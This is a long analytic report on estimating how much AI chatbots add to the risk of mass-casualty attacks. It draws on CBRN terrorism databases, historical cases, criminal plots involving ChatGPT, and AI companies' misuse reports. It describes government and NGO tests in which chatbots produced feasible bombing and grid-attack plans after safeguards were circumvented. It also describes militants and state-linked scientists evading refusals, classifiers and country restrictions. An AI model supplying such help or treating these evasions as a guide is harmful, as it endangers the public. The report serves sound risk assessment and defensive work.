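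A modeler in 1988 who had read everything in the American and British files and wanted to estimate how much a new technology would add to the risk of biological attack would have put the existing danger from the Soviet Union far too low. The estimate would have included the Soviet program, but probably with a handful of military sites and only a small chance of being used first. It would have included a small Iraqi program and omitted Aum Shinrikyo. Underestimating the Soviet program could also have led the modeler to overestimate what the technology would add to it, because new technology can add more risk to a program that has barely started than to an advanced one.

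Access to the intelligence would still have helped. The American government had made some of its accusations public, but many Western scientists found the Soviet explanation of the Sverdlovsk deaths plausible, though informants' accounts gave strong reasons to doubt it.

In late 2002, a modeler with the secret estimate would have put the probability that Iraq had biological weapons at perhaps 90 or 95 percent. The agencies disagreed seriously about the nuclear evidence, but there was no comparable disagreement about the biological evidence to warn a reader. The resulting estimate of expected deaths would have looked well informed, though it came entirely from weapons that did not exist. A modeler who used only public sources would probably have suspected Iraq too, because it had lied to inspectors for years, but would have had less reason to be almost certain. By March 2003, UN inspectors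 back in Iraq were saying publicly that they had found no evidence of mobile laboratories.

People who read the estimate also did not necessarily see the files behind it. The warnings about Curveball were in CIA operational messages that analysts at other agencies did not see, so an outside modeler with a security clearance would probably not have seen them either.

The same modeler would have had much better information about al-Qaeda, because by then American forces had captured its documents. CNN reporters found hundreds more in an abandoned safe house in November 2001 and gave them to three outside experts. CNN published the results two months later, including evidence that the group was trying to develop a nuclear device.

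## Which groups and individuals have sought mass-casualty weapons, and how often?

Outsiders could read al-Qaeda's files because its fighters left them behind when they fled. That seldom happens, so researchers have to estimate the attempt rate for non-state attackers from arrests, trials, claims of responsibility and news reports. The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research center at the University of Maryland, collects much of this evidence in two databases.

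### What the databases count

The POICN database (Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors) covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) incidents. Binder and Ackerman (2019) introduced it in *Pick Your POICN* with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. By the time Binder (2025) described its successor in *Foundational Datasets*, it had grown to 593 events, running into 2024. To be included, an event must be deliberate, involve actual, planned or threatened violence, and be the work of people not directed by a state. The database excludes crimes with no ideological motive.

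*A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014) includes plots that never became attacks in its count. It divides events into three stages, which are plot or pursuit, possession, and attack. The first stage begins as soon as a group discusses seeking a weapon and includes failed attempts to get one. Of 88 events in the United States up to 2013, 35 were plots or failed acquisitions, 6 were possession without use, and 47 were attacks.

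According to Binder, 77 percent of the 593 events involved a chemical agent, 22 percent a biological one, 10 percent radiological material and 3 percent an attempt to get nuclear material (some events fall into more than one category). About half of the biological events involved toxins such as ricin, which can't spread from person to person. Of all the events, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and 28 of those used a biological agent. Since 2011, every recorded biological attack has used a toxin.

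Binder counts 546 deaths from these agents over 35 years and thinks the true number is higher. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) counts 980, using an earlier version of the same database that ended in 2020. Binder includes only people killed by the agent itself, so some of the additional deaths in the 2023 paper may have been caused by explosives used in the same attacks.

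The second database, the Global Terrorism Database, holds more than 200,000 attacks of every kind since 1970. Under START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), an attack counts only if the attackers were "out the door" on their way to the target, so planning and buying supplies don't qualify. A cell that police arrest while it is still preparing can therefore appear in the first database but not in the second. START also lacks the records for 1993, which were lost before it took over the collection, and it warns that changes of method in 1998, 2008 and 2012 may explain part of any trend.

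*Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) found 353 chemical attacks in this database. Attacks peaked at 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five a year by 2020–2021.

### Four cases

Very few of these events came near mass casualties. In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (1998, updated until 2001), Carus looked for every case of terrorist involvement with biological agents in the twentieth century. He found 54 alleged cases and could substantiate 27. In eight of them a group got hold of an agent, in five it used or tried to use one, and in one it demonstrably harmed people.

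The Rajneeshees, a religious movement with a large commune in Wasco County, Oregon, wanted to keep other residents from voting in a county election in November 1984. That September, members contaminated restaurant salad bars with a bacterium that causes food poisoning, and about 751 people fell ill. Nobody died, and the group did not need to kill anyone to keep people from voting. It did not repeat the attack at the election, and the commune fell apart in 1985 after its guru publicly accused his own deputies of crimes. Health officials had not recognized the outbreak as deliberate until then. The first official account appeared in 1997.

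Aum Shinrikyo wanted to murder large numbers of people as a step towards seizing control of Japan. It had money, premises and trained scientists, and Carus compares its resources to those of some governments. It tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, apparently without making anybody ill, and laboratory work later showed that its anthrax was a vaccine strain. Aum had more success with chemical weapons, and its leading specialist in chemistry had a master's degree. It prepared its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway hastily because it expected a police raid, but the attack still killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. Police raided the sect two days later, and the arrests that followed ended the program.

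Al-Qaeda sought mass-casualty weapons and had an organized program by 2001. The 9/11 Commission reported that Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with an American degree in biological sciences, spent several months trying to grow anthrax for the group in a laboratory near Kandahar airport. The American invasion of Afghanistan ended this work, and Malaysia arrested Sufaat in December 2001. No public evidence shows that he had produced a usable weapon. How close he would have come with two more years is probably the most important unanswered question in this record.

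In the fall of 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence could not by itself prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had the training, laboratory access and anthrax he needed. He does not seem to have wanted to kill as many people as possible, since the letters named the disease or told readers to take penicillin. Investigators thought he may have wanted to revive interest in an anthrax vaccine.

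Ivins, the most capable, apparently had limited aims, while Aum and al-Qaeda wanted mass deaths and lacked the skill. Four cases can't establish a general pattern, but they fit Karnofsky's suggestion that few people have both the knowledge and the wish to kill on a large scale. They also show why an AI system that supplied the knowledge would matter more to a group like Aum than to someone like Ivins.

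### From cases to a rate

The number of attempts per year varies enormously with what counts as an attempt. The first four rows below use Binder's figures. The last row covers Aum, al-Qaeda, and R.I.S.E., which all worked on biological weapons intended to kill large numbers of people. Two young men in Chicago formed R.I.S.E. in 1972 to kill most of the human race and start again.

| What counts as an attempt | Number | Period | Per year |
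|---|---|---|---|
| Any CBRN event, including plots | 593 | 1990–2024 | 17 |
| CBRN attacks and attempted attacks | 284 | 1990–2024 | 8 |
| Biological events, including plots | about 132 | 1990–2024 | 3.8 |
| Biological attacks and attempted attacks | 28 | 1990–2024 | 0.8 |
| Groups seeking mass deaths with a biological weapon | 3 | 1970–2024 | 0.05 |

The top figure is about 300 times the bottom one. The biological rows alone span both values of N in the earlier illustrative calculation, 0.2 and 2 attempts a year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes one bioterrorism incident a year, causing up to tens of deaths, and cites other estimates of biocrime and bioterrorism from 0.35 to 3.5 a year. Many of the incidents behind such figures were hoaxes or threats. Each rate is useful for something, and a police force planning for poison scares should use a high one, but multiplying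 the top rate by the death toll of a pandemic gives a meaningless result.

Another approach is to skip attempts and count only successes. No non-state biological attack is known to have killed more than 100 people in the past 50 years. Suppose such attacks happen at random at a constant rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in 50 years is then

e^(−50r)

The probability of no attack in 50 years falls to 5 percent when 50r is about 3, so r is about 3/50, or 0.06. A higher rate would have produced at least one attack with more than 95 percent probability. The record therefore gives an upper bound of roughly 6 percent a year, or one attack every 17 years.

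This is a loose limit on N × P. The record is compatible with six serious attempts a year if one in a hundred succeeds, and with 60,000 expected deaths a year if a success would kill a million people. Choosing a best guess between zero and 6 percent requires a further assumption. Two standard statistical methods that assume no prior knowledge give 1 percent and 2 percent.

The bound also depends on the length of the record. A century without such an attack would lower it to 3 percent a year, but attackers in the 1920s had neither modern biology nor the internet. An estimator studying chatbots might prefer to start in late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Four years without an attack give a bound of 3/4, or 0.75 attacks a year, which is too high to constrain the estimate much.

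The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Binder traces the main surges to Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State in 2014–2017. At least 43 percent of all recorded attacks occurred in or near an active insurgency, and all those since 2021 have been in Ukraine and Russia. A long-run average combines years when a dangerous group was active with years when none was, so it can't show whether one will be active in 2027.

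Minor events may give an earlier signal than mass killings. If AI doubled the yearly chance of a large biological attack from 1 to 2 percent, decades could pass before anyone noticed. In Binder's database, no year since 2017 has had more than ten events of any type. If five a year were normal, chance alone would produce ten or more in only about 3 percent of years, so a doubling might soon be visible. Small counts can still mislead. Dolnik, writing soon after 2001, pointed out that nuclear incidents had doubled that year, but the increase was only two cases.

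Up-to-date counts also depend on someone continuing to collect the data. START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* lists its last update as December 31, 2024. In 2025, START's acting director wrote in the *Letter from the Director* that the center had lost about 40 percent of its annual budget to terminated grants and might start charging for data.

### People the record misses or miscounts

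START uses only public material, so it misses plots that police foiled in secret, and how much becomes public varies by country. The United States accounts for 35 percent of the 541 people in START's companion database of individual perpetrators, and Binder thinks the main reason is that American courts are relatively open. Chinese authorities reported 24 events in 35 years, and one group was responsible for 22 of them, all in 1998. Successful attacks can also be missing from the data. Carus notes that nearly all bioterrorists try to pass off their attacks as natural outbreaks, and the Rajneeshees succeeded for a year.

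Other entries make the threat look larger than it was. A conversation about poison can count as a plot. As Tin and colleagues explain, START records the agent a plotter intended to use, so someone who wanted anthrax but obtained something else is still counted under anthrax. Of Carus's 27 confirmed terrorist cases, 13 were threats or hoaxes.

Counting only ideologically motivated actors leaves out some of the most lethal people. Binder found 12 individuals who had each killed five or more people with CBRN agents, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one was known to have an advanced education. START's separate criminal database, which it describes as a prototype, covers 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, with at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. An estimate of casualties from any malicious user would have to include such cases.

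No database can list the people who wanted a mass-casualty weapon but never tried because it looked hopeless, though Binder's record includes a few who got as far as a plot. Of 32 plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, at least 12 led to a conventional plot. In Sydney in 2017, a cell directed by Islamic State dropped a chemical plan, tried and failed to put a bomb on an aircraft, and then returned to the chemical plan before police stopped them. Binder thinks many successful bombers and gunmen may also have considered chemical or biological weapons first, though nobody has shown this.

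People who consider an attack but don't try one matter because AI could change their minds, which would raise N, the number who try each year. Suppose 100 people a year seriously consider a biological attack and two of them try. The public record would show at most those two. If a chatbot convinces five of the other 98 that an attack is feasible, N rises from 2 to 7.

The effect could also be the opposite. Most terrorists use guns, vehicles and explosives because these work, and AI may make those easier to use too. Binder raises the possibility that a government might sensibly leave a weak chemical plot alone for a while if interfering would push the plotters towards a bomb. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that led a competent bomber to try making ricin and fail could save lives. That argument is much weaker for a contagious pathogen, because one success could outweigh a great many failures.

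### What US agencies say about today's groups

The U.S. Intelligence Community's 2026 threat assessment describes al-Qaeda and the Islamic State (ISIS) as significantly weaker than at their peaks. Al-Qaeda probably has 15,000 to 28,000 members and ISIS 12,000 to 18,000, and their recent growth has come mostly from local conflicts in Africa. The agencies think al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen and the ISIS branches in South Asia and Syria are the most likely to support attacks abroad. Both organizations still intend to attack the United States, but they increasingly try to do so by recruiting and encouraging people who already live there.

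The chapter doesn't mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the assessment's separate chapter on weapons of mass destruction deals with states. The assessment therefore contains no public judgment on whether any terrorist group is seeking such a weapon. The agencies have said more in the past. According to Carus, George Tenet of the CIA told senators in 1997 that terrorist groups were increasingly looking into chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The omission in 2026 could mean that the agencies see little activity, or that they see some and have kept it for classified briefings.

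Membership figures are a poor substitute, because Aum's weapons work depended on a few specialists and the FBI attributes the anthrax letters to one man. The agencies also judge that the most likely terrorist attack in the United States would come from a lone offender already living there, such as the man who killed 15 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. In Binder's ideological database, individuals account for 14 percent of events and formal groups for 64 percent. If lone offenders are now the main concern for unconventional weapons too, an attempt rate drawn from that record mostly reflects other kinds of attackers.

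## What do criminal cases show about attackers' use of chatbots?

Since early 2025, police have repeatedly found chatbot conversations on the phones and computers of people who carried out or planned attacks. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova, 2026), an October analysis for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, examines about a dozen plots in which attackers used generative AI.

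The researchers looked for plots in Europe and North America in which AI played some part in preparing violence, excluding the many militants who use it only to make or spread propaganda. They report "at least eleven" plots since the beginning of 2025 but then say they analyze twelve, so the count is best quoted as "about a dozen". Details of some cases are still secret. In late August 2026, for example, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that he used AI in the planning but have disclosed little else.

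A dozen plots in under two years is a small part of all terrorism. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*, an Associated Press article by Lorne Cook (2026), reports that Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted 45 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025, including foiled and failed ones. At that rate there would have been about 80 during the period ICCT covers. Chatbots would have figured in only about one in seven of those even if all twelve plots had been in the EU, which they weren't. The comparison is rough because Europol keeps no figures on young people who attack for the thrill of violence, and because police may not look for chatbot use or may not disclose it when they find it.

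*Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that two analysts at the publication Militant Wire found a significant increase in plots involving chatbots during 2025. But chatbot use was growing across the whole population at the time, so the number of attackers using chatbots would probably have risen even if AI made no difference to terrorism.

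### Three bombings and a ricin plot

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, shot himself inside a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition, the legality of fireworks and how to buy a gun without identifying himself, Fortune (2025) reported. He left notes calling the explosion a stunt and a "wake up call" for the nation's troubles.

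The technology site Tom's Hardware reported that some of the answers were crucial to his planning. OpenAI told Scripps News that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities. Both accounts can be true, since an answer may be crucial to a plan and still be easy to find with a search engine. Marginal uplift depends on how he would have managed without the chatbot, and police didn't need to establish that to explain the explosion.

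In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus set off a bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and was the only person killed. Cliffipedia's *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, attributes the attack to promortalism and efilism, fringe beliefs that life is not worth living or creating. Federal agents arrested Daniel Park the following month. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* accuses him of shipping and paying for large quantities of an explosive ingredient. Prosecutors also said he had spent about two weeks running experiments with Bartkus in Bartkus's garage.

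The FBI said that an AI chat program had helped with planning the Palm Springs explosion, but reports differ on who used it. A CNBC headline in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, attributes the use to the "suspects", while Fox News' *Large explosion occurs outside Palm Springs fertility clinic* names only Park. A trial might have settled who used the program and what difference its answers made, but Park died in custody that June. The charge against him concerned the material he supplied. Asking a chatbot a question is seldom a crime in itself, so the charge doesn't show that the chatbot was unimportant.

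In November 2025 a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed 11 people, and India's National Investigation Agency later filed charges running to 7,500 pages. The Hitavada's *NIA chargesheet reveals abuse of AI platform for ‘terror engineering’* reports that one of the accused had searched YouTube and ChatGPT for how to make a rocket. The reported searches were about rockets, not the car bomb used in the attack, although Small Wars Journal titled its article on the case *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026). The accused also had help from an accomplice who had researched rockets himself.

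The same month, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested three men over a plot to use ricin. The main suspect, Ahmed Mohiuddin Saiyed, had a medical degree from China but had failed the exam he needed to practice in India. According to Indago's *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), he had turned his home in Hyderabad into a crude laboratory on behalf of the Islamic State's branch in South Asia. A handler abroad sent him detailed instructions, and he used search engines and ChatGPT to look up materials and where to get them. He had not isolated the toxin or chosen a way to deliver it.

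On this account, the handler did most of the teaching, and ChatGPT helped with research that Saiyed was also doing through search engines. His failure to make ricin is weak evidence about whether the chatbot was useful, because police arrested him days after he bought some of his materials. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, treats the case as an early example of AI in a toxin plot and cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties.

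The evidence that ChatGPT played a part in the plot is weaker than two published accounts suggest. Alexe relies on an assessment from Indago, which drafted it with its own software from Indian press reports as a demonstration. Indago advises readers to verify critical details. The National Investigation Agency charged the three men in May 2026, and the official allegations reported in Rediff's *NIA charges Hyderabad doctor among 3 in ISIS bioterror conspiracy case* (2026) center on the foreign handlers and the home laboratory. The ICCT collection would exclude this case regardless, because it happened in India.

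### An armed group with its own AI units

Most of these attackers worked alone or in small cells. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, studied what a large organization does with the same tools. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members from both rival factions of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Juelich had worked on the group for almost a decade, and she says in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), on the site of a Maryland intelligence-sharing center, that getting people to talk took a great deal of trust.

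Former members said both factions had specialist units that managed accounts and paid subscriptions for several chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots and passed their questions up to commanders. Foreign jihadists, some linked to the Islamic State, brought laptops and trained selected leaders, and one session drew 30 to 50 people. The units asked about captured weapons, explosive devices and tactics, and they reviewed attacks afterward to see what had gone wrong. Trained users could often get around a chatbot's refusal to answer.

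Several interviewees thought AI had made the group more effective. One said it had made their bombs more powerful, and another said they had learned to send 20 fighters where they would once have sent 200. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," a former fighter says in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). But The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that when one faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that fighters could clear trenches, eighteen men died in training and eight made the jump.

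Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that it enabled any attack that would otherwise not have happened. She relies on people's memories, without logs like those police had in Las Vegas. However, members of two hostile factions gave broadly similar accounts, which makes it less likely that they made them up.

Sources disagree on when the interviews took place. The Washington Examiner says 2025 and 2026, while Small Wars Journal puts most of them in 2023 and 2024. The later dates seem more plausible, since former members described training sessions as late as 2025. The difference affects which models the fighters could have used, and therefore how far their experience applies to current models.

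Some interviewees said that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons in the past. Juelich takes this as a warning, though she found that the group's use of AI "remains conventional". The units may be the more important finding for estimating risk, because a group that already has trained operators and outside support could turn to a new kind of weapon without first having to learn how to use AI.

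### What investigators can see

An investigation can connect a chatbot question to a person, a motive and an act. Chatbot companies receive questions about explosives from students, novelists and miners, and often can't tell from the text alone who is asking. Police in Las Vegas had Livelsberger's questions, his notes explaining himself and the wrecked truck. In Hyderabad, investigators could compare Saiyed's ChatGPT history with his purchases and the messages from his handler.

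Complete logs also show how long an attacker relied on a chatbot and for what. Livelsberger asked his questions over about an hour. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a 16-year-old in Finland spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan before he stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025. A laboratory trial of novices measures whether a chatbot improves their technique, but it would miss any effect that months of use might have on whether somebody attacks at all.

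Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organization that works against violent extremism, says there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is turning more people into terrorists, though chatbots can validate grievances and shorten the path to violence (Prior 2026, *AI Chatbots Emerge As New Terror Planning Tools For Al-Qaeda*). If chatbots do shorten that path, the number of attempted attacks could rise even if the number of people with extreme beliefs does not. Criminal cases can't settle whether chatbots have these effects, because they don't show what someone like the Finnish boy would have done without one.

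### How the cases can mislead

Criminal case files include only people who attacked or got caught. Someone who gave up after a chatbot refused to help leaves no criminal case, so the files omit people whom safeguards stopped. They also omit careful attackers who have not been found. Alexe points out that people can run open-source models on their own machines, where the early stages of a plot are hard to observe. The public cases probably overrepresent people who typed incriminating questions into a popular service and took few precautions.

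Investigators may also notice AI more readily than whatever it replaced. If 30 percent of young men routinely look things up with a chatbot, about 30 percent of young male attackers would have chatbot histories even if the answers never helped any of them. To detect uplift, a researcher would have to compare how far similar plots got with and without AI, and a dozen varied cases are far too few for that.

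The evidence is also uneven. Both Livelsberger and Bartkus died in their attacks, so nobody could ask them what the chatbot had contributed or what they would have done without it. When suspects survive, prosecutors may keep the logs sealed until trial. They choose which messages to publish, and a striking question to ChatGPT gets more attention than a page of ordinary web searches. In some cases a company holds the evidence long before the police do. AFP reports that OpenAI had banned an account linked to the attacker in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, eight months before the February 2026 shooting there, but had not told the police.

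### From car bombs to mass-casualty weapons

Nearly all of these cases involved guns, knives or explosives, so they give little direct information about biological or chemical attacks. A bomber can find an old manual and usually needs only to fill a few gaps. Making a pathogen involves many difficult laboratory steps, and a chatbot that helps a bomber may not help with those. The plots also can't show how many people want to cause a pandemic, since an attacker who wants to be notorious or to kill particular enemies has no obvious use for one.

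Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke, who study terrorists' use of technology, draw on Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists typically adopt inventions that are cheap, simple, easy to conceal and on sale to anyone. Chatbots fit that description well, but biological weapons don't. The fast spread of chatbots among attackers therefore doesn't imply that they will soon take up pathogens, unless AI makes pathogens much easier to work with.

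The cases do show that people planning violence are willing to ask. Before 2025 someone could have argued that attackers would avoid commercial chatbots for fear of leaving a record. Livelsberger, Saiyed and Boko Haram's commanders used them anyway, even for subjects that a company might be expected to watch. This affects the calculation, because AI adds to an attacker's chance of success only if he uses it. If a share u of attackers do, and the number of attempts stays the same, then

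added harm = N × u × (P₁ − P₀) × H

In the earlier illustration, AI added 20 expected deaths a year on the assumption that every small group used it. If only a quarter did, it would add 5. Criminal cases are one of the few public sources of evidence on u, the share of small groups that use AI, and they make a value close to zero hard to defend.

Criminal cases don't establish how often people pursuing mass-casualty weapons would use chatbots. People attempting something much harder may need more advice and ask more often. But they may also be more cautious, because they would expect questions about pathogens to attract attention. The ricin plot suggests that at least one person considering a toxin wasn't deterred.

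### Tests of what chatbots will say

News coverage often presents these cases alongside tests of chatbots. In spring 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for the US Congress, posed as users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that two of the platforms produced plans for a mass-casualty bombing and the other two produced plans for attacking the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them feasible.

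GAO randomly assigned the platforms to the scenarios and labeled them A to D in its results, so readers can't tell from its summary which company's product is safer. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

Other testers have found that help is similarly available. Researchers for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence, and eight of nine chatbots were willing to help, according to Euronews (2026). DW reported that Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog, sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist use to 27 models and judged 32 percent of the answers "genuinely usable".

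In all these tests, the researchers supplied the intent. The results bear on P, and would be the same however many people outside the tests wanted to carry out a bombing. GAO's finding about speed may matter most for attackers who lose interest quickly. Righetti expected most would-be terrorists to quit within months, so getting a plan in an afternoon could keep some of them going. But planning is usually the quick part of a biological weapons effort, and neither of GAO's scenarios involved a chemical or biological agent.

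GAO's prompts set off safeguards on every platform, including refusals and account suspensions, before its investigators got around them. A suspension also leaves the company with a record of the request, whether or not police ever open a case.

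## What do AI companies learn from watching their own users?

Police usually see a suspect's chatbot history after an attack or an arrest. The company that runs the chatbot can see the conversation while the person is still planning, and it also sees people the police never hear about. Anthropic's fullest account of what it sees is its misuse report of September 10, 2026, which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report includes five cases of biological research and one of missile design. Anthropic does not claim that the biologists were building weapons, but one expert who reviewed the report thinks some of them were.

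### From an automated flag to a ban

Detection often starts with a classifier, a program that scans requests for signs of prohibited use and can block the answer. Many blocked requests are harmless, so investigators look at the account's other conversations and at any linked accounts. Anthropic argues that sophisticated users make each request look innocent, and that warning signs appear only when someone reads the whole record. Other companies also supply leads. OpenAI says in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) that a tip from WhatsApp started its investigation of a scam network in Cambodia.

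Investigators then try to work out who the user is. Sometimes account data is enough to link a user to a known group. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that hackers had reportedly used to send fraudulent messages. Users can also reveal who they are through their requests. According to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, an Iranian hacking group asked Google's chatbot for help with a script that contained the addresses of the group's own control servers. This disclosure helped disrupt the group's campaign.

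But users can lie about who they are. A person in China working on an anti-torpedo weapon posed as an American defense manufacturer. Anthropic concluded that the user was connected to a Chinese defense manufacturer but could not say which one. A drone team in Russia claimed to have funding from the Ministry of Defence. Anthropic could not verify this and judged that the team members were freelancers.

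When investigators conclude that an account is breaking the rules, the company bans it, adjusts its classifiers and sometimes informs other companies or the authorities. Bans don't always keep people out. The operator in one of the biology cases returned within days.

### The five biology cases

In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for months. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which would give the virus a new or stronger ability to spread and evade immunity. The application suggested that civilians were doing the research, but the work would take place at a military institute. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries and some details of the research.

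Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer Claude. Many were virologists, with links to civilian and military institutions. The platform's developer set up a competitor's model to handle questions that Claude would refuse. Claude later helped edit write-ups of the chikungunya work, so Anthropic inferred that the project had gone beyond a proposal.

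Another researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages working with Claude on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease outside the lungs. The virus has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections but does not yet spread efficiently between humans. Anthropic found the researcher's institutional setting credible and the plan very preliminary. The company's classifiers had kept the researcher on its weakest models, and it judged Claude's help "primarily clerical".

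Anthropic found a grant application through a reseller's account. It came from a state-associated laboratory that planned to work with live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The applicant wanted to study how these viruses suppress the immune system and described an experiment that would weaken the virus. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, and the classifier did not stop it.

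The last two cases involved toxins. One researcher, in a state-supported program, built a catalog of venom toxins and software for designing new ones, with the stated aim of developing painkillers and other drugs. The other redesigned toxins for a national research program and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in quarterly progress reports. Anthropic banned both researchers for using Claude from countries it does not serve. Its classifier had let most of the work through because it is designed to catch information that would help novices make known weapons.

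All five cases involved working scientists, and none involved a novice or a terrorist group. Anthropic sees the cases as evidence that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" routinely evade its controls to use Claude for dual-use work, but not as evidence that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer.

### Research or weapons development?

Jacob Klein, who runs threat intelligence at Anthropic, told The New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, though he found gain-of-function work at a military institution concerning. In the same article, Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs under President Obama, described the cases as the work of state-sponsored weapons developers. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who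 also reviewed the report, said it supported fears that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

Weber's interpretation depends partly on what he already believes about governments. He told the newspaper that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. The State Department's public findings support this claim about Russia and North Korea but do not go that far on China. Readers can't tell which finding applies because Anthropic did not name the countries. The Times does not say whether Weber knew which countries they were.

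Some of the suspicious details are weak evidence. Anyone in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to conceal their location to use Claude, whether they are developing a vaccine or a weapon. The military institute is stronger evidence, but armies also do defensive research, as the U.S. Army did at the laboratory where Bruce Ivins worked. The toxin researcher might have wanted vague reports either to hide a weapons project or to protect unpublished results.

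What an analyst should conclude from such details depends on the analyst's starting estimate. Suppose an analyst thinks that one in 20 projects of this kind serves a weapons program, then learns a detail that is three times as common in weapons projects as in others. The odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19, a probability of about 14 percent. A second analyst who started at even odds would reach 75 percent from the same detail. Weber and Anthropic could therefore agree about everything in the conversations and still disagree about what the scientists were doing.

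Several kinds of evidence could bring them closer together, and Anthropic holds only some of it.

| Evidence | Who might hold it |
|---|---|
| The names of the institutions and the exact agents | Anthropic, and perhaps the authorities it informed |
| Who commissioned the work, and for what purpose | The institutes' commanders and funders, or an agency with an informant or intercepts |
| Whether anyone at the same institute works on delivering an agent as a weapon | The institute's staff, defectors, or agencies that track its purchases and test sites |
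| What the scientists asked after Claude refused | The companies whose models answered |
| Whether a vaccine, treatment or published paper follows | Anyone, but possibly years later |

Orders from above would be the best evidence of what the work is for, because the scientists themselves might not know. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Biopreparat program thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Even a user's full confession might therefore not reveal the work's purpose.

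Anthropic's evidence also overlaps with what governments have already published. Anthropic was more worried about the venom project because international compliance assessments had raised concerns about that country's work on the same class of toxins. A risk modeler who cited the case as fresh support for those assessments would count some of the evidence twice.

### The missile work in Yemen

In the missile case, the group's purpose is clearer than its identity. Anthropic found a cell in northern Yemen with three programs: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometers, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which can maneuver at more than five times the speed of sound. The cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers to write guidance and control software. It test-fired the guided rocket,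 apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell put a working weapon into service.

Anthropic does not name the group behind the work or say how confident it is about who was responsible. The New York Times wrote that the context makes clear it was the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. The headline of Harisi (2026), *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software*, also goes further than Anthropic did. The inference is reasonable, since few other groups in Yemen could attempt a 2,000-kilometer missile, but it comes from journalists.

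Anthropic is more explicit about its confidence outside the weapons cases. It attributes campaigns to copy Claude's abilities to particular Chinese AI companies "with high confidence", and describes its attribution of one espionage operation as consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. In the weapons cases it mostly writes "we assess", which is less useful to an estimator than the American agencies' separate ratings for likelihood and confidence.

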